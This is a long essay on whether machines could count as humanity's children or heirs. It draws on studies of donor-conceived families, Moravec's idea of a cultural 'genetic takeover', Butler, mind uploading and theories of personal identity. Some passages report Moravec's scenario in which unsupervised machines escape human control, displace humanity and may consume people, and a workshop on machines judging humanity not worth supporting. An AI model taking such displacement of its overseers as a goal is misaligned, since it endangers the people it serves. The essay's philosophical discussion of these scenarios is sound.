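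The psychologist Susan Golombok and her team at Cambridge have made that comparison since about 2000, visiting British families when the children were 1, 2, 3, 7, 10 and 14. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* (Golombok, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports the findings at age 20. Evolutionary psychologists had argued that natural selection favours parents who invest most in their own genetic offspring, and the team predicted that these young adults would be less well adjusted and get on less well with their mothers than those conceived without help.

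The researchers interviewed 117 mothers and rated the interviews for warmth and conflict. Most of the mothers also completed questionnaires, as did 70 of the young adults. A child psychiatrist who did not know what the study was about rated the mothers' descriptions of any problems.

| | Surrogacy | Egg donation | Sperm donation | Unassisted conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 22 | 17 | 26 | 52 |
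| Genetic parents in the family | Usually both | Father | Mother | Both |
| Parents who had told the child by age 20 | 22 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Family problems, as mothers scored them (0–100) | 10.9 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| Flourishing, as young adults scored it | 46.5 | 46.6 | 47.1 | 47.6 |

The prediction failed. Golombok and colleagues found no significant difference between the assisted and unassisted families in the mothers' mental health, the quality of relationships or the young adults' adjustment on the questionnaires. The difference in the psychiatrist's ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The flourishing scale covers purpose and self-esteem as well as relationships, so it measures some of what Velleman fears is at risk, and its four averages are almost the same.

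The missing genetic tie seems to trouble parents more than children. Within the donor families, mothers who had used donor eggs reported more family problems than those who had used donor sperm. The team had found the same when the children were 14, in *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Reproductive Donation* (Golombok, Ilioi and colleagues, 2017), which compared 87 assisted families with 54 others. The children did not share this view at 20, and the team suspects that the mothers' own insecurity explains it. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Created Using Egg Donation* (Imrie, Lysons and colleagues, 2023) compared 72 egg-donation families with 50 who had used IVF with their own eggs and sperm. When the children were five, the egg-donation parents were more stressed and less confident, but they interacted with their children in nearly the same way as the IVF parents. An earlier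 paper on children's perspectives at that age (Imrie, Lysons and colleagues, 2021) found that egg-donation children rated their relationships with their mothers as warmer than IVF children did.

The age-20 results call for caution. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between assisted and unassisted families, but probably not a small one. Families who wanted to keep the donor secret had been more likely to drop out early. The team could not ethically question young people who did not know how they were conceived, so only eight people conceived with donor sperm completed the questionnaires. The paper also reports that young adults from sperm donation described poorer family communication than those from egg donation. This looks doubtful, because the sperm-donation group has the better average on the paper's own scale, where a higher score is worse.

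The study also didn't test what happens when the whole genetic tie is missing, because every child in it had at least one genetic parent at home, and most of those born through surrogacy had two. Velleman could add that someone may be cheerful and fond of her mother and still not know herself well. But he claims that acquaintance with relatives is a basic good, and if people can go without half of it for twenty years with no clear effect on their lives, it is less basic than he thinks.

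### What people ask about their origins

Many donor-conceived people want to know where they came from. Golombok and colleagues cite American studies in which young people looked for their donors and other children of the same donor, either online or through clinics whose donors had agreed to be named. Some who learned how they were conceived as teenagers or adults were angry and felt their parents had deceived them. Among the families Golombok followed, mothers who had told their children before the age of seven were less anxious and had fewer conflicts with them when the children were 20, although parents who tell early may differ in other ways.

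How donor-conceived people think of the donor may also depend on their age, when they found out and what kind of family they live in. Hertz, Nelson and Kramer (2013) examined these three factors in *Donor conceived offspring conceive of the donor*. Kramer works for the Donor Sibling Registry, a website that puts genetic relatives in touch. Surveys that recruit through such sites reach people who have already decided to look, so they can't be used to estimate how many others are indifferent.

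Wanting to know about one's genetic parents is different from wanting a relationship with them. Haslanger quotes a long-term study of adopted people and their birth mothers, which found that adopted people search mainly to learn whom they look like and where they come from. Even after a successful reunion, the adoptive mother usually remains more important to them than the birth mother.

British law protects this narrower interest. The United Kingdom ended anonymous donation in 2005, on the grounds, as Velleman reports, that a child has a right to know its parentage. Someone conceived from a donation made under the new rules can learn the donor's name at 18. The law does not require the donor to meet anyone, and it is of little use to people whose parents never tell them there was a donor. Velleman would go much further and stop donor conception. Haslanger accepts that children should have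 basic knowledge of their origins where it is available, and that lying to them about it is probably wrong. The law therefore covers roughly what the two agree on. It gives the right to the child, who may never use it, and does not address whether anyone's DNA ought to continue.

### Whether parents want DNA or children

Parents also have an interest in the genetic tie, and many go through years of fertility treatment to have a genetically related child. In *Reproductive cloning and a (kind of) genetic fallacy*, Levy and Lotz (2005) argue that a close genetic link to one's children has no moral value, and that believing it does has bad consequences. They were responding to the proposal that infertile couples be allowed to clone themselves, if cloning became safe, so that they could have genetically related children. They also feared that cloning would leave fewer families willing to adopt.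 Their title plays on the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a thing by its origin. Parents could easily make this error, because in most families the people who share genes also share a home, a history and a sense of humour, and parents could mistakenly attribute the rest to the genes.

A reply, *Cloning and Adoption* (2008), argues that some couples have defensible reasons for wanting genetic offspring. Rulli (2014) claims that such reasons, with the possible exception of the wish to experience pregnancy, are too weak to override a duty to adopt a child instead of creating one. These claims need not conflict, because a reason can be defensible and still be outweighed by a child's need for a home.

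*A lot of people want kids*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a thought experiment to test whether people value DNA itself. It imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, making them immune to every illness without changing their personality. The page predicts that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would be after some hesitation. It also notes that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas people intent on spreading their genes would pay the banks. The page acknowledges that a few people may value their genes for the genes' own sake.

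It is plausible that parents would go on loving a daughter whose DNA had gone, but this doesn't show that people are indifferent, beforehand, to whose child they are going to have. The daughter who gets the treatment is already her parents' daughter. They conceived her, they have loved her for years, and she still has her father's laugh. Parents who would welcome a treatment that changed the chemistry of her cells might still be horrified to learn that a clinic had used the wrong embryo.

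Even Velleman could accept the treatment. He thinks relatives serve as mirrors because they are like us, and the daughter would be as good a mirror afterwards as before. He says that a perfect double, who need not be a relative, would fall under his concept of himself. The alien duplicate who shares no ancestor with us would therefore show its human counterpart more about himself than his own brother could. On Velleman's account, DNA is valuable mainly because it makes relatives alike. Only the part about family stories requires actual descent, and the evidence for a need is weakest there.

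### Where the analogy with machines stops

Parents and children can fully belong to each other without a genetic tie, which should encourage anyone who hopes to see machines as our heirs. A machine's lack of human DNA is not enough to show that it could not be our child in some sense worth caring about.

But an adopted child is a biological human. She has a human body, gets hungry and frightened, wants to be held, and learns to talk as other babies do. Her genome, like anyone's, is nearly identical to her adoptive parents'. The draft paper *Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* measures relatedness by how many generations separate people from a common ancestor. By that measure she is related to her adoptive parents too, though more distantly than a cousin, while a machine has no common ancestor with them. The paper also argues that such ties do not justify partiality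 towards our species.

All the children in these studies therefore have human DNA, and the families differ only in whose it is. A patient who needs a transfusion doesn't need a relative's blood, but that doesn't show she could do without human blood. Someone may develop a good substitute one day, but doctors will have to test it to know whether it works. Likewise, the adoption studies don't count against machines, because they include no case like a machine.

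The difference also appears at the level of the whole species. Suppose that every hospital shuffled its newborns, so that nobody grew up with a genetic parent. Each family would lose its genetic continuity, which Velleman would consider a catastrophe. Humanity would keep its own, because the next generation would carry the same DNA, distributed among different households. So adoption resembles succession by machines, in passing on knowledge but not genes, only at the level of a single household.

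Machines are in one respect closer to donor-conceived children than to adopted ones. Adoption meets the needs of a child who already exists, which is much of why people admire it, whereas makers create machines for their own purposes. If the machines turned out to have needs, Velleman's question about whether this was a good way for them to have come into the world would apply with some force.

Adoption is also a problem for resting the case on inherited knowledge, as the roboticist Hans Moravec does when he calls future machines our "mind children". An adopted baby is her parents' daughter before she has learned anything from them. A teacher may later pass on more of humanity's knowledge to her than they ever will, but that won't make him her father. She is theirs because they have taken responsibility for her and, as she grows, because she comes to love them back.

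## Moravec's robots: heirs by culture instead of genes

When Moravec called robots our children, he meant children of the whole species. He believed that humans inherit culture as well as genes, that culture grows far faster, and that machines will eventually carry it on without us. *Human Culture* (Moravec 1987), a paper for a workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos, described this as a genetic takeover already under way. Moravec brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *Mind Children* (1988), published the paper in 1989, and returned to the idea in *Robot* (1998).

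### From clay to DNA

The phrase "genetic takeover" comes from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who wanted to explain how heredity began. He thought that DNA was too elaborate to have come first. Cells need complicated machinery to copy DNA, and they need DNA to build that machinery. Even RNA, its simpler relative, is hard to make without living things. Cairns-Smith compared the problem to a stone arch, which cannot stand until the last stone is in place. Builders lay the stones on a scaffold, which they remove once the arch is complete. He suggested that clay was the scaffold for our genes.

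Clay crystals grow from water that contains the right minerals, and when a crystal breaks, each piece can go on growing. Crystals also have flaws in their regular pattern. If a growing crystal repeats its flaws in each new layer, its pieces inherit them, and natural selection can begin. In porous sandstone, for example, crystals that are too loose would wash away and crystals that are too dense would block the water that feeds them, so crystals of intermediate density would spread. Some clays might also hold carbon compounds that help them grow. Over time those compounds could become more complex, until one of them, an early RNA, could copy itself. *The Origin of Life*, a website about such theories, points out that an organism at this stage has more than one kind of hereditary material. The newer material is so much more efficient that the clay disappears.

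The evidence for this is poor. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, quoted in Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, reject the theory, partly because nobody had convincingly shown that clay crystals have heredity. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little experimental support for it, but he thought the principle of a takeover was sound, and Moravec's argument depends only on that principle.

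But even if Cairns-Smith was right about clay, his theory doesn't support the idea that we would survive in our machines. In his account, DNA took over heredity without copying the clay's pattern of flaws, so the old patterns were lost. Richard Dawkins, who liked the theory, wrote that no trace of such early replicators would remain in living things today. If humanity is to live on in robots, they must receive something from us that DNA never received from clay.

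### Two inheritances

Moravec's answer is culture. *Mind Children* says that our remote ancestors depended almost entirely on their genes, while we also depend on a growing store of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Printing and later inventions have sped up its growth. *Escape Velocity*, the opening chapter of *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), contrasts a village and a stone axe with Manhattan and a microprocessor, and says that culture moved "much too fast for our biology to have kept up". Our brains still suit villages of a couple of hundred relatives and friends.

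Culture still depends on human bodies, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Moravec expects them eventually to repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, completing the takeover. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick suggests that something similar may already have happened elsewhere, and that most intelligence in the universe may no longer be biological.

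In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes how robots would acquire a culture to pass on. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2040. The first would only follow programs, and would mostly have "the personality of a washing machine". A decade later, owners could train the second generation by saying "good!" or "bad!". The third would have a working model of the world and the people in it, so it could watch someone do a job and imitate it. By 2040, the fourth would reason as well as people and design its own successors.

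To argue that the robots would be us, Moravec compares them to children. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Platt suggested to him that such machines would bring about our demise. Moravec replied that they would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) quotes his reason from *Robot*, that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. Robin Hanson has since made a similar claim about AI systems.

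Moravec did not always put it so confidently. In his 1994 essay, he says that humanity will have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. In *Mind Children* he writes that cultural change will sweep the human race away and that its own "artificial progeny" will usurp it. The word "usurp" suggests that humanity would not live on in these machines, even though they are its offspring.

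### Butler's rival kingdom

Samuel Butler predicted machine successors 124 years before the Los Alamos workshop. He was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand when he read *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. In his account, all machines descend from the lever, and watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may yet replace them entirely. People take the place of natural selection by keeping the useful machines.

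Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that we will become to these machines what horses and dogs are to us. He expects them to treat us kindly, since they will need us to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. He then calls for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

Butler's machines succeed us without being our heirs. They descend from other machines, in a line parallel to ours, and people give them care and better parts but not a culture. They have no jealousy, shame or regret. Butler's engineers are no more the machines' parents than a farmer who chooses which bulls to breed is the father of the calves.

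Two years later, in an essay reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler took nearly the opposite view and called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures that will triumph over us. He saw them as extra limbs, and a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. People, he argued, are the children of their tools and institutions as well as of their parents: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". This is very close to Moravec's second inheritance, except that the heirs are human and the machines are part of what they inherit. By 1872 Butler had changed his mind again and feared that machines would live on us as parasites, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines.

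Moravec's robots are a rival kind of being, as in the letter of 1863, but they also inherit what people learned, as in the essay of 1865. A robot's motors and chips descend from earlier motors and chips, while its language and arithmetic come from us. Moravec calls the robot our child because of what it learned, and disregards its body.

### How people inherit what others learned

Researchers on cultural evolution treat learned information as a system of inheritance, and to that extent they support Moravec. People get their genes from two parents at conception, but they can learn from anyone at any age, and can leave one teacher for a better one. They can also learn things a teacher discovered late in life. As a result, customs can spread even if they lead their followers to have fewer children. A celibate priest with two hundred pupils, for example, may have many cultural descendants despite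 having no genetic ones.

It is harder to explain how culture stays accurate, since human memory is much less reliable than DNA. Part of the explanation is that people copy more than they need to. In one experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a transparent box, adding some steps that visibly did nothing. The chimpanzees mostly skipped those steps, whereas the children copied them. Copying steps that seem useless can preserve a technique that works for reasons nobody understands.

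Having many teachers also helps. Suppose that pupils mishear a certain detail in one lesson out of a hundred, and that these mistakes are independent. If the detail passes down a single chain of teachers and pupils, the chance that it gets through a hundred generations without error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each pupil instead hears it from three teachers and believes the majority, at least two of the three lessons must go wrong to mislead the pupil, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Almost all the next generation's teachers will have the detail right, so the error rate stays near that level however many generations follow. In this way, a population can keep knowledge that a single family would lose.

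In practice, people tend to make the same mistakes because their minds work in similar ways. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that listeners partly reconstruct what they hear, and that culture is stable largely because they reconstruct it in similar ways. A story about a jealous brother can survive many careless retellings because listeners know what jealousy is and can fill in what was left out. Robots could copy files far more accurately than people copy stories, and Platt notes that one robot could send a new skill to others as easily as it could send a program. But if Sperber is right, human minds help keep human culture stable. Machines that don't feel jealousy as we do might copy the story perfectly but understand it quite differently.

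Some of this research also bears on whether culture could ever escape from genes. *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, a blog post, discusses a paper that applies the Price equation to culture. The equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where z measures some trait in an individual, w is the number of descendants that the individual leaves, E and the bars denote averages, and Δ is the change from one generation to the next. The covariance term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term covers changes that happen in transmission, such as a pupil's mistakes. For genes, w counts offspring, and for culture it counts the people who learn from someone.

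According to the blog post, the paper shows that culture cannot become independent of genetic evolution. We would expect this among humans because, if a custom leaves its followers with few children, genes that make people resist the custom will tend to spread. But this reasoning applies only to learners with genes, and Moravec expects culture to one day have learners without them, so it does not count against the takeover he predicts.

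### Setting a broken leg

Much of culture depends on having a human body and a human life. People have lullabies, table manners and funerals because they have babies, get hungry and die. After our extinction, the machines that run the ports would know how to set a broken leg and could keep a perfect description of an Irish wake, but there would be no people to treat or mourn.

Other parts of culture depend much less on human bodies. A robot that used Euclid's proofs to find new ones would be doing geometry, not just storing it. Moravec's robots are supposed to use and improve what they learn, which makes them better heirs than a library. Culture includes practices as well as information, and machines might well continue some of those practices.

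How much human culture would last is uncertain. Moravec imagines machines that leave Earth, lose touch with their human customers and repeatedly redesign themselves. He calls them Exes because they are former companies or former humans. Each has a constitution that rarely changes and serves as both its DNA and its moral code, and competition determines which constitutions last. Moravec thinks that former companies will probably keep much of corporate law, and that former humans will stay decent, partly because a good reputation benefits them. He also expects the companies' inbuilt laws to matter less as the machines alter themselves.

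Platt explains Moravec's optimism about values by comparing the initial programming we give robots to the DNA from which a child grows. By this analogy, even very clever robots should keep many of our priorities. But the Exes, unlike a child, can redesign themselves from scratch, and competition would preserve our values only where they happened to be useful.

George Eliot raised a deeper worry in her last book, published in 1879. Her narrator imagines that unconscious machines have replaced us and fill the planet with activity as intricate as human language, including "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions". Such machines might preserve every joke without finding any of them funny. The information would survive, but it would mean nothing to anyone. Moravec's case depends on his belief that machines will develop a consciousness comparable to ours, and facts about how information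 passes from one machine to another cannot settle whether they will.

### The scribes who kept Sumerian

Even if conscious machines keep up a great deal of human culture, it doesn't follow that we have survived. People and their culture can survive separately. A family can live on after its language dies out, for example, if the last speaker's grandchildren speak Spanish instead.

Culture can also outlive the people it came from. People stopped speaking Sumerian as a mother tongue roughly four thousand years ago, but Babylonian scribes, who spoke an unrelated language, kept studying and copying it for many centuries. These scribes inherited Sumerian culture, and some probably had Sumerian ancestors too, but learning the language did not make anyone a Sumerian. In the same way, machines could inherit human culture without being human and without us surviving in them.

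One passage in *Mind Children* suggests why Moravec thought otherwise. He says that when we die, our genes usually survive in our relatives, but too much of our mental life is lost. That is sadly true, but most of what is lost is private memory and feeling, such as what a woman remembers of her mother's kitchen or how she felt about the man she didn't marry. Culture is what she shared with other people, so it was always likely to survive her. Saving her private memories and feelings would mean saving her, and Moravec did propose moving people's minds into machines. But that is a hope of preserving individuals, and if it is needed, passing on culture was not enough.

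Moravec also told Platt that robots are much more likely than biological children to resurrect us, and that they might reconstruct the whole of human society by tracing the movements of atoms backwards. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an extract from a later book in which an expanding computer absorbs the old universe and keeps its inhabitants as simulations, or "living memories". If the robots really continued us, we would not need to be resurrected in order to survive, though someone could still want both heirs and resurrection, as parents love their children and would still rather not die.

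In *Just Another Artifact*, Bryson and Kime recall a 1995 workshop where participants, including Moravec, discussed machines that made every critical decision and would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. They think that both the hopes and the fears about AI come from identifying too closely with machines that seem to share our language and intelligence. This may explain why people so easily include robots in "we". A feeling of kinship with something that talks like us is weak evidence that we would survive in it, though Bryson and Kime's explanation doesn't prove that the robots would be strangers.

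### What children do to their parents

Every generation dies, but we don't call that extinction, because the next generation is of the same kind. If everyone on an island died childless and left their houses to well-trained robots, we would say that the islanders had died out. Moravec's comparison with children works only if robots are the same kind of being as us in whatever way matters, which is the point in dispute.

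A closer parallel, from biology, is pseudoextinction, in which an entire species gradually changes into another. The old species is gone, but its members have living descendants. Moravec could say that humanity will end this way. However, the new species is born from the old one, whereas his robots develop alongside people who keep having human children until the human line stops.

Moravec's account of how humanity ends is not much like family life either. Robot companies first support all humans in a retirement that starts at birth. Humans keep the vote and hold the robots in what he calls "disenfranchised bondage", though engineers have designed the robots to enjoy it. Then some companies fail and abandon their research divisions in space, where the machines evolve without supervision and spread back towards Earth. Moravec told Platt that humanity would not last long after that, but that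 the takeover would be "swift and painless". In the 1994 essay, he writes that machines which fall behind are likely to be eaten by their neighbours, and that this may also happen routinely to humans who stay on Earth too long.

Many parents are delighted when their children surpass them. They raised and love those children, and they usually hope for grandchildren. Raising and loving a robot could conceivably make it somebody's child, as adoption does. If a couple raised a robot that came to love them, and it later built and raised others, those robots would have a fair claim to be the couple's grandchildren, and the family might go on for centuries. But the machines that take over in Moravec's story descend from the abandoned research divisions of bankrupt companies.

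## People who become machines part by part

In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec admits that people who expect to live for a very long time will be disappointed if their artificial children outshine them. He thinks a long life would lose much of its point if the machines had to explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. He therefore proposed that people become machines themselves. If this worked, humanity's successors would be the same individuals as before, with the same memories.

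### Two routes out of the brain

In Moravec's thought experiment, a patient lies awake in an operating theatre, beside a computer that has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens her skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on her brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detect the signals that pass between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of how brains work to write a program that models this layer. The program gets the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its output matches the tissue's almost perfectly.

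The patient then gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's signals to the rest of her brain. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and sucks away the old cells. It then moves its hand a fraction of a millimetre deeper and starts on the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty and her mind runs on the computer, though she has never lost her train of thought. When the surgeon withdraws its hand, her old body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, she opens her eyes in a new body.

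Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes the same operation on clumps of about 100 neurons. Philosophers often imagine a finer version, in which surgeons replace one neuron at a time with an artificial one that stays in the skull and affects its neighbours as the old cell did. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that such parts need not copy every detail. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he argues that a substitute only has to have the same important effects, because brains could not work if each part were sensitive to everything that happened inside the others.

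The other route is to scan a whole brain and build a computer model from the scan, called a brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the brain because it reproduces the same internal causes and effects, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the brain's behaviour a simulation. For squeamish people, Moravec suggested a computer worn like glasses that studies its owner until it can fool her friends on the phone. This would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood holiday she had never mentioned, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would have her memory of the holiday or report that it had none.

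Moravec's surgeon measures tissue, writes a program to replace it and destroys the tissue, as in the scan, but does this one layer at a time. The gradual route seems much safer because there is no moment at which the patient stops and a copy starts. But after the program takes over, each old layer still receives signals and reacts to them, although its output no longer affects the rest of the brain. If finer instruments let the surgeon leave every layer in place, the operation would end with a living brain in the skull and an emulation of it in the computer, and the surgeon could reconnect the brain. So Moravec's gradual transfer yields one patient instead of two only because the surgeon destroys the tissue. This objection is weaker against artificial neurons that surgeons fit one at a time, because the discarded cells never form a second working brain.

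Pressing the button also cannot confirm that the patient's experience has survived. If the program sends exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, she will say that she feels no different whether or not it's true, because those signals control her speech. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that her experience would survive, since it is hard to believe that it could fade away while she went on sincerely describing it in full. His argument is a good reason for optimism.

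### "Us" and "them"

Minsky expects the same future to come from replacing body parts. He describes hearts as pumps and muscles as motors, and expects engineers to replace them all. He says exchanging your brain for someone else's would not help, because you would lose the knowledge and processes that make up your identity. He expects people to attach accessories to their brains, perhaps through millions of electrodes in the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves, and eventually to replace every part, which he says will make us into machines. He asks whether machines will replace us, and answers that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them".

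This is a good answer for people who have replaced their own parts. If your grandmother gets an artificial hip, then a heart, then a device that restores her failing memory, there is no day on which she stops being human. But Minsky then recommends Moravec's phrase "mind-children", and he ends by saying that robots will inherit the Earth but "they will be our children", which implies that they are different individuals from us. He also discusses new brains that would start life already knowing a great deal, and asks how many of them we should make and who should choose their attributes. Those would be new individuals too, so the argument about replacing parts doesn't apply to them.

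Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". One of his reasons is that our civilisation already combines humans and machines, and that the intelligence to come will still represent it. He expects the two to merge inside people's heads, first through implants and then through billions of nanobots, robots small enough to travel in the brain's capillaries. He says biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part will at least double in power every year. If the machine part began with a thousandth of the power of someone's brain, it would do about half of that person's thinking after ten years and 99.9% after twenty.

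If a woman became a machine part by part over decades, her friends would have no reason at any point to think that she had left them. That reasoning does not apply to a machine that was never part of anybody. Sharing a civilisation with us does not make such a machine human, just as wheat and horses are not human despite belonging to human civilisation for thousands of years.

Kurzweil also says that even non-biological intelligence will derive from biological design, because engineers will learn how the brain works and copy its principles. This argument is stronger for an emulation, whose design comes from one particular woman's brain, than for a machine that borrows only general principles. Borrowing those principles wouldn't by itself make a machine human, just as copying the hooks on burrs didn't make Velcro a plant.

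He expects readers to ask what will still be clearly human once nobody can tell people from machines. His remaining reason is his answer, that ours is the species that inherently tries to reach beyond its limits. Someone who fills her brain with nanobots to understand more physics is acting on that drive. But the drive explains why people build things, not whether what they build is human. It also fails as a definition of humanity, since it would include an ambitious alien and cast doubt on whether a contented monk is human.

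So all three reasons apply better to people who merge with machines than to machines that people build separately. Kurzweil partly answers this objection by predicting that our understanding of "human" will move beyond its biological origins, and it may. He also expects some people to refuse enhancement, and says that the new intelligences will look to them like devoted servants. Those people, at least, would still distinguish between themselves and the new intelligences.

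### Whether the patient survives

Minsky and Kurzweil assume that people remain the same people even after they merge with machines or are emulated. A popular theory supports them. It holds that a person lasts through time by psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. An old man may remember nothing of his first day at school, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being twenty, and so on back. Moravec holds a similar view, which he calls pattern identity, that a person is the process going on in a head and body and "the rest is mere jelly".

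Minsky roughly estimates how much information a transfer would have to save. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research reviewed experiments in which people studied text, pictures and nonsense syllables, and found that nobody learned and retained more than about 2 bits per second for long. Learning at that rate for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would add up to about 3 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. This surprisingly small figure covers only what people could recall in tests. It leaves out things like how someone teases her brother, and Minsky only guesses that skills such as painting and skiing need similarly little. The bits are also spread among some hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, so a surgeon couldn't simply read them off.

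The philosopher Eric Olson rejects the whole approach. In *The Human Animal* (1997), he defends animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism. The animal sitting in your chair has a working brain and seems to be thinking. If you were something other than that animal, two things would be thinking your thoughts, and you could not tell which you were. The simplest conclusion is that you are the animal. On this view, you existed before you could think, and you could survive in a coma after you had stopped thinking.

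On this view, Moravec's patient dies when her body does, and the emulation is a new being that seems to remember her life. An animalist can accept an artificial hip or heart, because the animal stays alive. But replacing neurons one by one, along with everything else, must end the animal's life at some point, even if nobody can say exactly when. Animalism has its own awkward consequence. If surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, and the person who woke up there remembered your wedding, an animalist would say that you were still the original animal, now missing that part of your brain.

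Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, also draws on biology, treating organisms as processes that produce, organise and regulate themselves. He doubts that systems that depend on assembly lines and power grids could do the same. This seems too strict as a test for persons, because someone on a dialysis machine depends on the power grid and is still a person.

Derek Parfit thought all sides were wrong to assume that "Will it be me?" must always have a definite answer. As Coseru explains, he reached this view by denying that a person is anything over and above a body and a series of mental states. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future will have your memories, character and plans, whatever the cause, and not whether that person is you. He considered a machine that destroys your body and builds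 a replica on Mars, and concluded that using it would be about as good as ordinary survival.

### One scan, two emulations

Parfit's strongest argument comes from cases in which one person becomes two. Suppose a hospital scans Ruth's brain on Monday, destroying it in the process, and loads the scan into two computers, one in Leeds and one in Lima. Two emulations wake up, and each remembers Monday's breakfast and asks for Ruth's husband.

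The one in Leeds and the one in Lima can't both be Ruth, because they would then be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was playing chess, and one could die while the other lived. It's no better to say that only one of them is Ruth, because they have exactly the same relation to her. The remaining possibility is that neither is Ruth. But if the computer in Lima had failed to start, Ruth would have woken up in Leeds, according to the theory of psychological continuity. Her survival would then depend on whether a computer on another continent started, even though that made no difference to anything in Leeds.

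Some defenders of psychological continuity accept this and add a rule that a person survives only if she has no rival. Parfit argued instead that if having no rival is needed for identity but adds nothing worth wanting, then identity isn't what a person should care about. The emulation in Leeds has everything Ruth could have wanted from it whether or not the one in Lima exists, so making both is not a failure for her.

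Moravec answers that there is only one person at first. He compares a person to a message, which remains one message however many books print it. If someone destroyed one of two copies the instant it arrived, he says, nobody would have died, but destroying it after both had lived for a year would be murder. This avoids the contradiction only while the copies are identical. He agrees that there are two people after a year. Since they cannot both be the one who entered the machine, he too must explain how one person's life can continue in two.

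| | Psychological continuity | Parfit | Animalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons replace the brain's own, one by one | She survives | She keeps what matters | She dies, at latest with her last living cells |
| One scan, one emulation | She survives | She keeps what matters | She dies, and a new being begins |
| One scan, two emulations | She does not survive, if a rival rules it out | She keeps what matters, twice over | She dies, and two new beings begin |

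Parfit's view is hardest to accept when a scan leaves the original unharmed. Coseru reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider uses such a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. If Ruth were dying of cancer and walked out of the scanner, she would still be dying, and the healthy emulation might not comfort her much. Yet if the scanner had killed her at once, many people who share her reaction would say that she had moved into the computer. The emulation is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why the original living a few more months should change whether Ruth survives as the emulation.

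Copies would also make death a matter of degree. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot called Shriya who saves a backup every year. She dies while parachuting, and her friends restore her from a five-month-old backup. She has to retake her knitting course but has otherwise lost little. If her last backup had dated from when she was five, the accident would have been much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel asks whether the restored Shriya should go to prison for a crime she committed after the backup. She could reply that if her friends had started a second Shriya in March, nobody would blame that one for what the first did in July. An emulated human with a backup would raise the same questions.

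### If everyone crossed over

If every living person had the operation over the course of a century, and nobody had any more biological children, *Homo sapiens* would become extinct, because no member of the species would be left. Species normally become extinct when their last members die, but according to the theory of psychological continuity, the people who were the last members of *Homo sapiens* would all have survived.

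This differs from the island whose childless inhabitants left their houses to robots, because here the islanders would still be living there. In terms of the four questions, emulated people would not be biological humans, but they would be persons, and they would not need to be our descendants because they would be us. A husband whose wife had been emulated would have as much reason to put her first as he had before. If animalism is true, however, the process would have killed everyone on Earth over that same century and left billions of different persons who remember being them. Parfit's view makes the choice less stark, because it lets people ask whether the emulations really have our memories and attachments, and whether they feel anything, without first establishing whether they are us.

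The emulations' later changes to themselves might also weaken their tie to us. Moravec expects them to slow the onset of boredom, enlarge their memories and trade recollections with one another, until each remembers mostly what happened to other people. An emulation who replaced 5% of her remaining original memories every year would have about 8% of the originals after fifty years and 0.6% after a hundred. Each year's woman would be strongly continuous with the last, in an unbroken chain, but the woman at the end would remember almost nothing of the life that the operation was meant to save. Parfit thought that direct connections, such as memories, matter as well as the chain, and that they come in degrees.

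The emulations might eventually want children. A copy of yourself is not a child, since it starts with your whole past. Minsky imagines a program that examines two people's minds and compiles a merged one, which would at least have two parents. The child hardest to count as human is one that wasn't built from a scan of anyone.

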